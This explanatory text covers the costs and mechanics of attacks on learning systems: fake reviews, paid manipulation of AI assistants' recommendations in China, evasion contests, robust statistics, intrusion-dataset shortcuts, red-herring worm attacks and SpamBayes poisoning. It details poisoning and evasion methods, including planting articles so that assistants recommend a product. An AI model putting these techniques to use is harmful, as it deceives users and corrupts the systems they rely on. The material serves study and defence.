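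The good reviews worked for a while. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars before falling back within two to four weeks. Sales also rose. To check that the reviews caused this rise, the researchers looked at a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before that period missed the usual boost and sold worse than other products with fake reviews. Amazon publishes sales ranks but not sales figures, so the researchers could not determine how many sellers passed the break-even number. The break-even formula also leaves out the risk of punishment.

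Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on these products, and it seemed to choose the right ones. But the average delay was more than 100 days, while the average recruiting campaign lasted 23. By the time a review was deleted, it had already helped sell the product. If Amazon had deleted the same half immediately, sales from each surviving review would have had to cover the cost of two, and the break-even point for the cheaper product would have doubled to 4.8 sales. A platform that measures only how many fake reviews it eventually finds will miss the effect of this delay.

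In 2020 the researchers could find about 23 such groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. *How fake customer reviews do and don't work*, an article about the same research, estimates that as many as 4.5 million sellers found reviewers through the groups in a year. That seems too high, because the daily figures come to about 4.8 million requests a year and one seller can post many requests.

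### The trade in places in AI answers

In China, firms now sell placement in AI assistants' answers. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's consumer programme exposed part of this trade. In one case, somebody entered a made-up smart bracelet into a marketing tool, which wrote and published articles about it. Some assistants then recommended the bracelet. The press calls this "poisoning", although, as in the cases Microsoft found, it does not require changing the training data.

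For *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？*, *National Business Daily* reporters 宋 and 王 (2026) interviewed nine firms that offer the service. The firms typically charged 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700) for one "dialogue intent", meaning one kind of question that a customer might ask, and usually billed by the month. One firm tested delivery by writing ten versions of the question and checking that the brand appeared in the answers to at least eight. The raw material is low-quality promotional articles, which cost between ten and a few dozen yuan each, and sellers use AI to rewrite one article into dozens, hundreds or even thousands.

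The packages described by 古廿 (2026) in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* range from 9.9 yuan to several thousand. If a company makes 500 yuan on each robot vacuum cleaner (an invented figure), four extra sales a month cover a fee of 2,000 yuan. The company can't easily tell whether it gets those sales, because the delivery test counts mentions, not sales. Sellers guarantee a result but can supply only a probability, which nobody has properly tested. 古廿 adds that the answer can vary with the assistant, the wording and the user's account.

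The customers resemble those in the fake-review market, where well-known brands were almost absent. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报), found that customers were often new or second-tier brands that could not afford advertising on large platforms. Makers of health products and cosmetics were especially keen because their margins are high. The investigation appeared in June, three months after the broadcast, and found that the publicity had made more people aware of the trade. Sellers had merely renamed their services, using terms like "source management".

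Competition between customers reduces the gains. A worker at one firm told 宋 and 王 that a brand could appear in the answers one day and lose its place to another brand a couple of days later. A cat food client's results had dropped sharply, so the firm had to keep adding articles. When a company stops paying, the effect disappears. If all the brands in a market pay, they may spend the fees and still end up roughly where they started.

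According to 第一财经日报's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026), a report by the business newspaper Yicai, 70% of medium and large firms have a budget for generative engine optimization, but that figure includes honest work as well as manipulation. Figures for income from manipulation are weaker still. 洗碗机在转's *AI投毒产业链如何运作？* (2026), a self-published post, mentions earnings of 200,000 yuan a month, but people in the trade have an obvious reason to exaggerate. No study of this market yet matches the work on spam or fake reviews, in which researchers measured what buyers did.

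### Why query counts do not measure cost

Researchers who test attacks in the laboratory often measure cost by the number of queries, but this can be misleading, as a 2021 contest shows. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and a score below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked entrants by the number of successful evasions, then by how few queries they had used.

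Four teams achieved all 70 evasions. The winners used 320 queries, the runner-up 343, and the other two teams 608 and 9,982. But the winners were two people who made their final submission on day 42, while the contestant with 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the submission records, describe this as an eightfold difference in time, although two people for 42 days is 84 person-days, which is seven times 12. Even seven probably overstates the difference in work, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing. They had also planned an attack that needed many queries, and dropped it when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. The team with 9,982 queries had automated its attack and probably spent little human effort on it.

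If a query cost one cent, 9,982 queries would cost about $97 more than 320, less than a day's pay for a skilled programmer. The number of queries matters more when each one risks a ban or an alarm. A realistic estimate of an attack's cost has to include both the queries and the programmer's time.

Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% do not mention economics at all. More than half (57%) try to measure the cost of an attack or a defence, but they often leave out human time and expertise. In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than calculating how to alter a malicious file.

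### Making attacks unprofitable

A defence can work by making attacks unprofitable, even if some still succeed. In the invented campaign, a better filter might cut the pass rate from 40% to 15%. The 1.5 million advertisements that still get through would bring in only $750 against costs of $1,000, so a spammer who calculates this will stop, even though the filter performs poorly by the usual measures. The owner could also leave the pass rate at 40% and push the spammer's costs above $2,000, for example by making new accounts harder to obtain.

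Spam defences have had effects of this sort. According to Kanich and colleagues, lists of blocked senders forced spammers to send through other people's computers, which encouraged them to build botnets, and content filters forced them to write software that varies every message. Spam continued, but became a business for organised teams. The researchers suspected that even Storm's profit margin was thin enough for new defences to threaten it. But spammers also responded by sending more, so a defence that doesn't stop spam can place part of the burden on recipients.

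The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. An official of the China Advertising Association told 北京青年报 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives most weight to sources such as government websites and central media, and treats self-published accounts without a news licence as high-risk. If this works, sellers have to pay for articles on news sites instead of posting cheaply through such accounts. Some already do both. On 17 October DeepSeek said that its new search service filters out such manipulation. 寻空 (2026) observes in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that part of the trade's profit depends on assistants' poor judgement and should shrink as they improve. 寻空 adds that announcing a filter does not prove that it catches everything.

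Penalties have added little to the cost so far. A former prosecutor told the Beijing newspaper that such false claims can already break the law but that the authorities have pursued few cases. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes China's new standards for the industry, which cover contracts, pricing and manipulation but are voluntary.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that a system's owner estimate how likely an attack is from its costs and benefits to the attacker, multiply that likelihood by the damage the attack would do, and pay for a defence only if it costs much less than it saves. The attacker's gain and the owner's loss can differ, so a barely profitable attack may still do enough damage to justify an expensive defence.

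### Attackers who do not need a profit

Some attackers want something other than money. Marketplace reports that a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products, to show that such an attack could work. There was no deodorant to sell, so the attack was a pure loss by the profit formula. Other attackers want to do harm. *AI投毒产业链如何批量制造谣言？* (机型向导录, 2026), a self-published post and therefore a weak source, describes a Shanghai police case in which suspects used some 4,000 accounts to spread AI-written smears about a carmaker.

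For such people, the income term in the formula is whatever success is worth to them, which the owner usually cannot estimate. Higher costs still limit how often they can try. Suppose an attacker has $1,000, needs only one success, and has a 30% chance at each attempt. At $100 an attempt, the attacker can try ten times and has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. At $500 an attempt, an increase that would put most spammers out of business, the attacker can try only twice but still has a 51% chance. The owner therefore has to reduce the chance of success at each attempt, or the damage that a success can do. It is unclear how common such attackers are, because the studies of spam and fake reviews only looked at people who were selling something.

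### When AI makes attacks cheaper

A defence that relies on making attacks unprofitable can also fail when neither the filter nor the attacker's skill changes. If AI tools cut the cost of the invented campaign from $1,000 to $200, the break-even pass rate falls from 20% to 4%. At a 5% pass rate, the campaign then makes a $50 profit instead of a $750 loss.

The Chinese reports suggest that some costs have fallen about this far. According to 机型向导录, the tool in the March broadcast, which wrote and published articles automatically, cost 39.9 yuan. 洗碗机在转 says assistants were recommending the imaginary bracelet within two hours. 宋 and 王 describe sellers who publish AI-rewritten articles daily or even hourly. In 2022, Berlin considered it expensive to produce many variants of malicious software without an obvious common mark. For promotional text, this has become one of the cheapest steps. Low prices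 do not guarantee high profits, since competitors can buy the same tools and push each other out of the answers.

AI tools reduce some costs more than others. The $19.37 cost of a fake review in the example above covers the product, tax and fees, with nothing for writing. The seller pays for a purchase because Amazon marks reviews by people who bought the product as verified purchases, so having AI write the review saves nothing. A web page praising an imaginary bracelet requires no purchase, so once AI makes the writing nearly free, almost the only remaining cost is a place to publish it.

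## Weaknesses in learning algorithms

The cost of an attack also depends on the learning algorithm. The spammer in the running example beat naive Bayes with one extra word, although the algorithm had no bug. It counted the words and added up the scores correctly. The flaw is in its design goal of low average error on honest data, because an algorithm can achieve that and still be easy to exploit.

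### A training objective with no attacker in it

As explained earlier, the learning algorithm minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Neither the penalties for wrong answers nor the penalty for complexity depends on what a sender might do once the filter is running. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives an objective that does include an attacker. It picks the model with the smallest value of

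Σ max ℓ(y, f(x + δ)), taking the maximum over all changes δ with c(δ) ≤ B

Here δ is a change to the input, c(δ) is the cost of that change to the attacker, and B is the attacker's budget. In spam filtering, only harmful messages need to be treated this way, because honest senders don't want to disguise their messages.

Suppose "refinance" is the only informative word in the 100 spam messages that contain it. Each message scores 3.9, so the filter blocks them all and makes no errors. If B allows one added word, the worst change is to add "meeting", which lowers every score to 0.9. That is below the cut-off of 2.3, so the same model now makes 100 errors. Developers can approximate the second objective through adversarial training, which means training on altered inputs. The result depends heavily on the choice of c. Vorobeychik calls the common choices highly stylised because they usually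 measure the numerical size of a change and ignore, for example, whether the altered file still does its harm.

The theory behind ordinary learning also fails to guarantee accuracy on rare inputs. It guarantees that, with enough data, the model's expected loss will probably be close to the lowest that any candidate model could achieve. Expected loss weights each input by how often it occurs. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can therefore be wrong about most rare inputs and still have a low expected loss, and can even be 100% accurate while erring on inputs that have zero probability. Before mail filters existed, hardly any refinancing advertisements mentioned a meeting, so misclassifying one that did added almost nothing to the expected loss.

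### One record against ninety-nine

Suppose an auditing tool flags every expense claim that is more than twice the mean. A firm's past claims consist of 99 for $50 and one for $5,050. The large claim raises the mean from $50 to $100 and the tool's limit from $100 to $200, so an employee can now invent claims of $190 without being flagged. The median, the middle value when the claims are sorted by size, is still $50.

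Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) defines it as the smallest share of bad records with which an attacker can push an estimate arbitrarily far. With N honest records, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/(N + 1), or 1% for the 99 honest claims, because a single bad record can move it any distance if the record is large enough. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. A high breakdown point is not enough to make an estimator good, because a tool that always answered "$50" would have a breakdown point of 1 but learn nothing from the data.

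Many standard learning algorithms share the mean's weakness. Lecué and Lerasle show that one bad record can ruin least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data, and LASSO, a version with a penalty on complexity. The reason is partly computational. If the algorithm counted wrong answers, each record could add at most one to the total, and *k* bad records among N could change a model's measured error rate by at most 2k/N. Ten bad records in a thousand would shift it by at most two percentage points. But finding the model with the fewest wrong answers is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works. Developers therefore minimise a more convenient penalty, such as the squared error, which has no upper limit. A record off by 100 then counts as much as 10,000 records off by 1.

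*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* examines this substitution for a standard type of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. It proves a limit on how much malicious noise any algorithm can tolerate if it minimises a convex penalty, which is easy to minimise. The paper's algorithm does not use such a penalty, and it tolerates more noise than earlier efficient algorithms.

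### Fake ratings that look like real ones

The median protects against extreme values, but an attacker can sometimes move it without them. Suppose a product has 20 ratings at each level from one star to five, so the mean and the median are both 3. The seller buys 20 five-star ratings. The mean rises to 400/120, or 3.33. The median rises to 3.5, halfway between the 60th rating, a three, and the 61st, a four. The fakes are only a sixth of the data, far below the median's breakdown point, but they move the median more than the mean. One more fake would raise the median to 4 and the mean only to 3.35.

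A site could instead drop the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings before averaging. This removes 12 five-star ratings and 12 one-star ratings, but the one-star ratings in this example are all honest. The average of the rest is 3.42, so this defence also does worse than the plain mean. None of these methods distinguishes the 20 fake five-star ratings from the 20 real ones.

The breakdown point is therefore a poor measure of safety when an attacker can profit from a small error. A seller can gain from a rating change of a third of a star. A spammer only has to get the spam score below the cut-off, which took nine planted messages in the earlier example.

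### A limit on every learner

A better algorithm can't solve this problem completely. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples and an owner who wants an error rate below ε. They prove that if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

no learning algorithm can guarantee that error rate, however much data or computing power it has. For ε = 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

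The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. For example, a company's mail might contain only four kinds of message. Pill advertisements are certainly spam and staff memos are certainly legitimate. Either refinancing offers are spam and invoice reminders are legitimate, or the reverse, but the learner is not given this information. The attacker controls 100 of the 2,100 messages in each pile (4.8%). Of the remaining 2,000, 95% are pill advertisements in the spam pile and 95% are memos in the legitimate pile.

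| | If refinancing offers are spam | If invoice reminders are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled spam | 1,900 pill advertisements, 100 refinancing offers, 100 planted invoice reminders | 1,900 pill advertisements, 100 invoice reminders, 100 planted refinancing offers |
| Messages labelled legitimate | 1,900 memos, 100 invoice reminders, 100 planted refinancing offers | 1,900 memos, 100 refinancing offers, 100 planted invoice reminders |

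In both situations, each pile contains 100 refinancing offers and 100 invoice reminders. Any model the learner produces will, in at least one situation, be wrong about a kind of message that makes up 5% of either the honest spam or the honest legitimate mail. Collecting more data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the true rule, the distribution of honest messages and the state of the learner, and who has unlimited computing power. It also requires the learner to cope with any distribution of honest messages, so a company whose mail is easy to sort may do much better. The theorem therefore does not imply that every attacker who controls 4.8% of the data will cause a 5% error rate.

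The theorem also does not imply that a smaller share is safe. Kearns and Li prove that if β is below ε/4, which is 1.25% in the example, and there is enough data, a model that comes close to minimising disagreements with the training examples will very probably meet the target. However, finding such a model may take impractically long. Because ε is an average, a model can also meet the target and still err on the one message that a bidder cares about. The theorem does not cover evasion, which needs no control over training.

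Careless labelling errors do much less harm than errors chosen by an attacker. When labels are wrong at random, learners for many problems can, with enough examples, reach high accuracy at any error rate below one half. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but an attacker places every wrong label where it does the most damage.

It can also matter whether the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. A spammer's messages may end up anywhere in the training set, while a contractor who labels the data can pick from all of it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two kinds of attacker. The power to choose makes essentially no difference to what efficient algorithms can achieve if the learner has to work for every distribution of honest data, but it can make an enormous difference if the distribution is fixed. Under a standard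 assumption from cryptography, some problems have an efficient algorithm that tolerates a certain rate of corruption when the corrupted examples are random, but no efficient algorithm that gets even 51% accuracy when the attacker chooses them, even at a rate 10 or 1,000 times lower. Blanc and colleagues built these problems for the proof, so a real spam filter may not behave this way.

### Cues that cost nothing to fake

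Many learning algorithms also rely on cues that an attacker can easily change. A spammer who sells refinancing has to mention the offer somehow, but can add "meeting" without changing the offer. Naive Bayes doesn't account for this difference, because it weighs a word only by how well it has predicted the label in the past. It also puts no limit on how many harmless words can count in a message's favour, which is why padding spam with common words can work.

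One example comes from network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in internet traffic. Every data packet carries a counter called time-to-live (TTL). The sender's operating system sets it, typically to 64 or 128, and each machine that forwards the packet reduces it by one. In the popular dataset UNSW-NB15, normal and malicious traffic came from different machines, which can be identified by their TTL values. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports that TTL and the type of protocol were enough to separate normal from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy.

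One attack changed certain features of malicious traffic to look like normal traffic, and fooled every model tested. It required no access to any model. An earlier attack, cited for comparison, calculates its changes from a neural network's internals. In its developers' tests, those changes succeeded 79% of the time against other neural networks and 17% of the time against a decision tree.

The problem is old and widespread. *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) found similar artefacts in simulated traffic from 1999, and five detectors caught fewer attacks once real traffic was mixed in. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) cites a result in which the destination port alone, a number that indicates which service a connection is for, gave 70% to 100% accuracy on popular datasets. In *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), four models relied almost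 entirely on TTL, a packet field that drops by one at each router, because nearly all the machines that produced normal traffic were at the same distance on a campus network. Further analysis showed that the models also used a second shortcut.

Ordinary testing does not reveal such shortcuts. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, trained a detector on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on that dataset and on traffic from another network. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

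| Features removed | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.9972 | 0.05 |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.9972 | 0.03 |
| TTL, packet lengths and three further features | 0.9966 | 0.81 |

A developer who tested only on the first network would have seen no reason to prefer the last version. The second row also shows that removing suspicious features one group at a time can worsen results before improving them.

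The problem stems from both the way these datasets were created and the algorithms themselves, and a detector trained on real traffic might not learn the same shortcuts. But an algorithm that searches only for predictive cues will use whatever shortcuts it finds.

### Red herrings

An attacker can also plant the shortcut. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song studied programs that learn to recognise worms, malicious software that spreads by itself. One such program, part of a system called Polygraph, collects samples of a worm, looks for pieces of code that occur in all of them, and blocks any traffic that contains every piece. The worm needs some of these pieces to break into a computer.

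In what Newsome and colleagues call a red herring attack, a worm's author puts the same 400 pieces that do nothing in every copy. The learner includes them in its rule because they occur in every sample. The author then leaves one out, so new copies no longer match the rule. They get through until the learner catches one and updates the rule, and then the author leaves out the next piece. The learner's samples are all real worms with correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't help. A spammer could do the same to a filter that blocked only messages containing every word its spam samples had in common.

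In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, the learner stopped an ordinary worm after it had infected 4,990 of them. With red herrings added, the worm infected 330,000, even though the simulation favoured the defender by assuming that every update reached all computers instantly. A simpler version of the attack, in which each copy of the worm contains a random selection of red herrings and the attacker never has to react to updates, still infected 305,000.

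Polygraph's naive Bayes learner resists red herrings. It sets its cut-off according to the scores of harmless traffic, so extra pieces in the worm only make it easier to catch. But Newsome and colleagues found another attack that works against this learner. The attacker picks features that occur together in a small part of the harmless traffic, say 5%, and puts a random 30% of them in each copy of the worm. The learner comes to associate all of these features with worms. Harmless traffic that contains the full set can then score higher than the worm, so the defender must either block that traffic or let every copy of the worm through.

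Other learners of this type can't fully escape the problem. *Limits of Learning-based Signature* derives lower bounds on how quickly any such pattern-extraction algorithm can learn a correct rule when an adversary supplies the samples. Kearns and Li had already shown that learning from only one class is risky. A learner that sees only spam and has to find a rule of the form "block messages that contain all of these words" can't tolerate a malicious share of ε/(n − 1) or more in its training samples, where *n* is the number of possible words and ε is the target error rate. For 21 words and a 5% target, the limit is 0.25%, about a twentieth of the limit for learners that see both classes.

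### Neural networks and newer models

Researchers who study neural networks call a feature "non-robust" if it helps to predict the label on honest data but a small change to the input can reverse it. "Meeting" is non-robust in this sense, though anyone can see the change. Vorobeychik describes how noise that a person cannot see can alter the output of an otherwise accurate image classifier, and says this finding did much to stimulate interest in the field. The usual training objective rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could notice it.

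*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to network traffic. It describes the shortcuts in two widely used datasets as "fragile and non-robust features" and attributes them to a lack of variety in the data. It finds that neural networks trained on such data often do well on similar traffic but badly on traffic from elsewhere.

More flexible models do not always depend more on shortcuts. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, used a dataset whose creators had recorded different types of attack on different days, so the time of a connection revealed its label. With the time as an input, a detector built from decision trees improved its average F1 from 93% to 99%. A linear model gained nothing, because it could not represent the rule "attack if the time falls within one of these periods".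 A neural network could in principle represent this rule, but its score fell to 84% and varied greatly between runs.

Atif and Ali compared XGBoost, which uses decision trees, with RoBERTa, a language model they adapted to read each connection as a line of text. The two models performed equally well on the network they were trained on. On the other network, XGBoost's F1 was 15 points higher, and RoBERTa raised false alarms on 78% of normal connections. When the researchers altered malicious traffic to evade detection, RoBERTa did about 17 points better at medium attack strength. They suspect that it benefited from seeing the name of each feature, which XGBoost did not see. A newer type of model can therefore be more resistant to attackers even if it copes worse with a change of network. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is tiny by 2026 standards, so this result does not show how today's AI assistants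 would compare.

### What regularisation buys

Regularisation adds the complexity penalty λρ(f) to the training objective. This makes a low error on old data more likely to carry over to new data from the same distribution, but it doesn't guarantee anything about data from an attacker. LASSO, for example, includes such a penalty and still breaks down after one bad record.

Regularisation can help against evasion if it limits how much each harmless word can lower a message's score. Halving every weight in the email filter, along with the cut-off, changes no decisions. If the company instead lets no harmless word subtract more than 0.5, the spammer needs four harmless words rather than one to bring the refinancing advertisement's score from 3.9 to below 2.3. Such a limit protects any filter that adds up word scores, provided that the spammer can only add harmless words and can add only a few.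 Spammers can easily add more, so the limit gives little protection unless long padding puts readers off.

The limit also affects legitimate mail. If a bank's adviser writes to arrange a meeting about refinancing, the original filter gives the message a score of 0.9 and delivers it. Under the new limit, the message scores 3.4 and goes to the junk folder.

### What robust estimators buy

Robust estimators limit the influence of bad records on a result. The median is the simplest. When data are clean and follow a bell curve, it needs about 57% more records than the mean to reach the same precision, so this protection requires extra data even if no attack occurs.

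Lecué and Lerasle build on a compromise called the median of means, which splits the records at random into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If it splits the 100 expense claims into five blocks of 20, four blocks average $50 and the one with the large claim averages $300, so the result is $50. The method withstands bad records as long as they affect fewer than half of the blocks. To be sure of withstanding the 20 fake ratings, a site would need at least 41 blocks. Each block would hold only about three ratings, so its average would be very imprecise.

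Other methods keep a single model but replace the squared error with a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors. The developer must choose where the slower growth starts, balancing resistance to bad records against bias in the result. Lecué and Lerasle warn that these methods work when the labels are wrong, but that a single grossly wrong input can make them fail completely. This is a serious limitation for email, where staff usually control the labels and the spammer writes the inputs.

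Deleting outliers in advance carries a different risk in fraud detection, where the unusual record may be the one the auditor is looking for. It can be reasonable to exclude the $5,050 claim when calculating what is normal, but someone should still ask about it.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains a further difficulty for a filter that tracks thousands of words. Suppose an attacker can replace a share β of the records, and the owner takes the median of each feature separately. Each median is off by about β standard deviations, but the attacker can shift all *d* features at once, so the combined error can reach about β√d standard deviations. If the attacker replaces 1% of the records and there are 10,000 features, each median is off by about 0.01 standard deviations, too little to notice, while the combined error can reach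 about one standard deviation.

The Tukey median, an estimator statisticians have long known, avoids this growth, but computing it exactly is impractical when there are many features. Efficient alternatives have existed only since about 2016. Planted records that shift the average in some direction also increase the spread of the data in that direction, so one of these algorithms looks for a direction with too much spread, removes or downweights the most extreme records along it, and repeats.

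These methods need an assumption about the honest data. If the honest records follow a bell curve with a known spread, the best achievable error is about β, or 0.01 in the example. If the owner knows only a limit on their spread, the best achievable error is about √β, or 0.1 of that limit. More data does not reduce the error below these levels, because the attacker's share stays the same. If the honest data do not fit the assumption, the algorithm may remove the wrong records. For instance, a company's few messages in Portuguese could look like a planted cluster.

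### What choosing features buys

An owner can also remove features that are easy to fake from the model, so that an attacker gains nothing by changing those features alone. However, the owner has to know which features are easy to fake, and the remaining features must still contain enough information for the model to make useful predictions.

Roy and Minu tested this by restricting their detectors to 55 features that describe how traffic behaves, such as its volume and timing. All four types of detector improved. The average F1 of the one built from boosted decision trees rose from 88% to 93%, although this gain is smaller than the variation between the researchers' three runs. But the same detector went from catching 28% of DNS beaconing to catching none. In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through quiet, ordinary-looking lookups of internet addresses. Without the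 other features, none of the detectors could distinguish these lookups from normal traffic. An attacker who knew this would choose DNS beaconing, so the higher average F1 would offer little protection.

### Does resistance have to cost accuracy?

Papernot and colleagues argue that there are "possibly unavoidable" tensions between a model's accuracy, its complexity and its resistance to attack. They present a theorem about the trade-off between accuracy and resistance when a model learns from limited data. More simply, a model chosen for another reason, such as being hard to fool, can't be more accurate on honest data than the best model for that data, and may be less accurate. This doesn't show that resistance must reduce accuracy, since the same model might be best for both purposes.

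In a hypothetical example, half of a company's mail is spam. A filter that uses a cue that is expensive to fake correctly classifies 90% of both spam and legitimate mail. A filter that uses a cue that is free to fake correctly classifies 98% of each until spammers start faking it. When all of them do, this filter misses all the spam and its overall accuracy falls to 49%. The two filters are equally accurate when about one in six spam messages carries the fake cue. Below that level, the company is better off with the filter that uses the free cue.

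A spam filter that ignores "meeting" will make more mistakes on honest messages, because the word really is more common in legitimate mail. Two studies of intrusion detection seem to contradict the idea of a trade-off, but the features they removed included artifacts of how the datasets were built, which a model loses little by giving up. When Atif and Ali removed the suspicious features, F1 fell by only 0.0006 on the original network and rose from 0.05 to 0.81 on the other. Roy and Minu's detectors improved on average. Neither study tested whether removing the features helped against an attacker.

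Atif and Ali's comparison of the two types of model is better evidence against a fixed trade-off. XGBoost and RoBERTa were equally accurate on the original network, but RoBERTa withstood evasion much better. Models that are equally accurate on data that no attacker has manipulated can therefore differ greatly in their resistance to attack, and an owner who has measured only accuracy may be able to gain some resistance without losing accuracy. The drawback in this case was RoBERTa's false alarms on the other network, which a company would not discover until it moved the detector there.

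## Attacks through training data

A model that resists attack today may not resist it after the next retraining, because outsiders write much of the data that systems learn from. They can use this data to attack a model in several ways.

| Way in | What the attacker contributes | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on received mail | Messages | The company's staff, or the filter itself |
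| User reports | Clicks on "spam" or "not spam" | The attacker |
| Ratings | Scores from fake accounts | The attacker |
| Scraped web pages | Text on pages that a crawler visits | Nobody, if the model simply learns to continue text |
| Downloaded datasets | New content at web addresses that the dataset lists | The dataset's maker, in advance |
| Downloaded models | Any part of the training | The supplier |

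Attackers can do harm even when they control only the training examples and somebody else labels them. NIST (2025) calls this a clean-label attack. For example, anyone can submit a file to the platforms where security companies collect suspicious software, and antivirus tools then label the file.

An attacker may have poisoned a downloaded model before its owner had any data to check. Inspecting the owner's training data does not show whether the supplier's data was poisoned.

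### Choosing the poison

An attacker who can add to the training data has to decide what to add. In general form, the problem is to

choose P to maximise G(f_P), with |P| ≤ ε|D|

where f_P is the model that minimises the usual training objective over D and P together.

Here D is the honest training data, P is the set of points the attacker adds, and ε limits the size of P relative to D. G is the attacker's gain from a given model. For a spammer, it might be the number of advertisements that pass the filter. For a bidder, it is 1 if the filter blocks the rival's offer and 0 otherwise. The problem has two levels because the learning algorithm has its own problem to solve for each choice of P. P affects the gain only through the trained model.

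Comparing two sets of poison therefore means training two models, which makes the search slow. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, take G to be the error rate on future data. They call an exact solution intractable and develop shortcuts. In one, the attacker first picks a "decoy" model that makes many errors on future data but few on the training data, and then looks for points that would lead training to that model, a search that is fast once the decoy is fixed.

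Koh and colleagues also prove that if some set of poison points can produce a given logistic regression model or support vector machine, then copies of just two points, one with each label, can produce it too. Logistic regression and support vector machines are standard learning algorithms that add up weighted features. The proof assumes that the owner's rules for rejecting data stay fixed and that the data the rules accept form a region with a simple (convex) shape.

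### The attack on SpamBayes

For some filters, the attacker can work out the best poisoning messages by reasoning alone. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) for SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined a company that regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's mail. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the company labels every attack message as spam. Those labels are correct, so more careful labelling would not help.

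SpamBayes first gives each word *w* a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

raw score = N_L × S(w) / [N_L × S(w) + N_S × L(w)]

N_S and N_L are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and S(w) and L(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. Suppose a company's training data has 5,000 messages of each kind. An attacker sends 101 messages that contain both "meeting" and the name of one of the company's clients, and the company adds them to the training data as spam.

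| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's name | 10 | 0, then 101 | 0 | 0.91 |
| "Meeting" | 1,000 | 50, then 151 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The client's name appears in only ten legitimate messages, so 101 new ones outweigh them. The new messages hardly change the score of "meeting", because it appears in a thousand legitimate messages. This is also why the attacker in the earlier example needed 996 messages to turn "meeting" into a sign of spam. But many of the words that distinguish a company's mail are rare, such as the names of clients and products, and rare words are the easiest to turn into signs of spam.

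The filter then pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value *x*:

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × raw score] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets the strength of the pull. The pull gives little protection here because the client's name is no longer rare after 101 attack messages.

Finally, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them into a message score using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling statistical tests. It accepts messages that score up to 0.15 and marks those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as "unsure". Without the smoothing step, a message whose only informative words are "meeting" and the client's name scores almost 0 before the attack and about 0.54 afterwards, which is "unsure". A message with "meeting" and four such names rises to about 0.93, so the filter marks it as spam.

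Under these formulas, adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Every extra word therefore either helps the attacker or makes no difference. The best attack for someone who knows nothing about the company's mail is to send every possible word, and a dictionary comes close to that.

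Nelson and colleagues tried this "dictionary attack" with a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 (about 1%), SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues expected that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate.

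An attacker who can guess some of the words in a particular message, such as a rival's offer, can get the filter to block it by sending spam that contains those words. Nelson and colleagues simulated this "focused attack" with 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000, letting the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Guessing some of the words is often enough because the spam scores of those words rise sharply, while the scores of the other words in the message fall only slightly.

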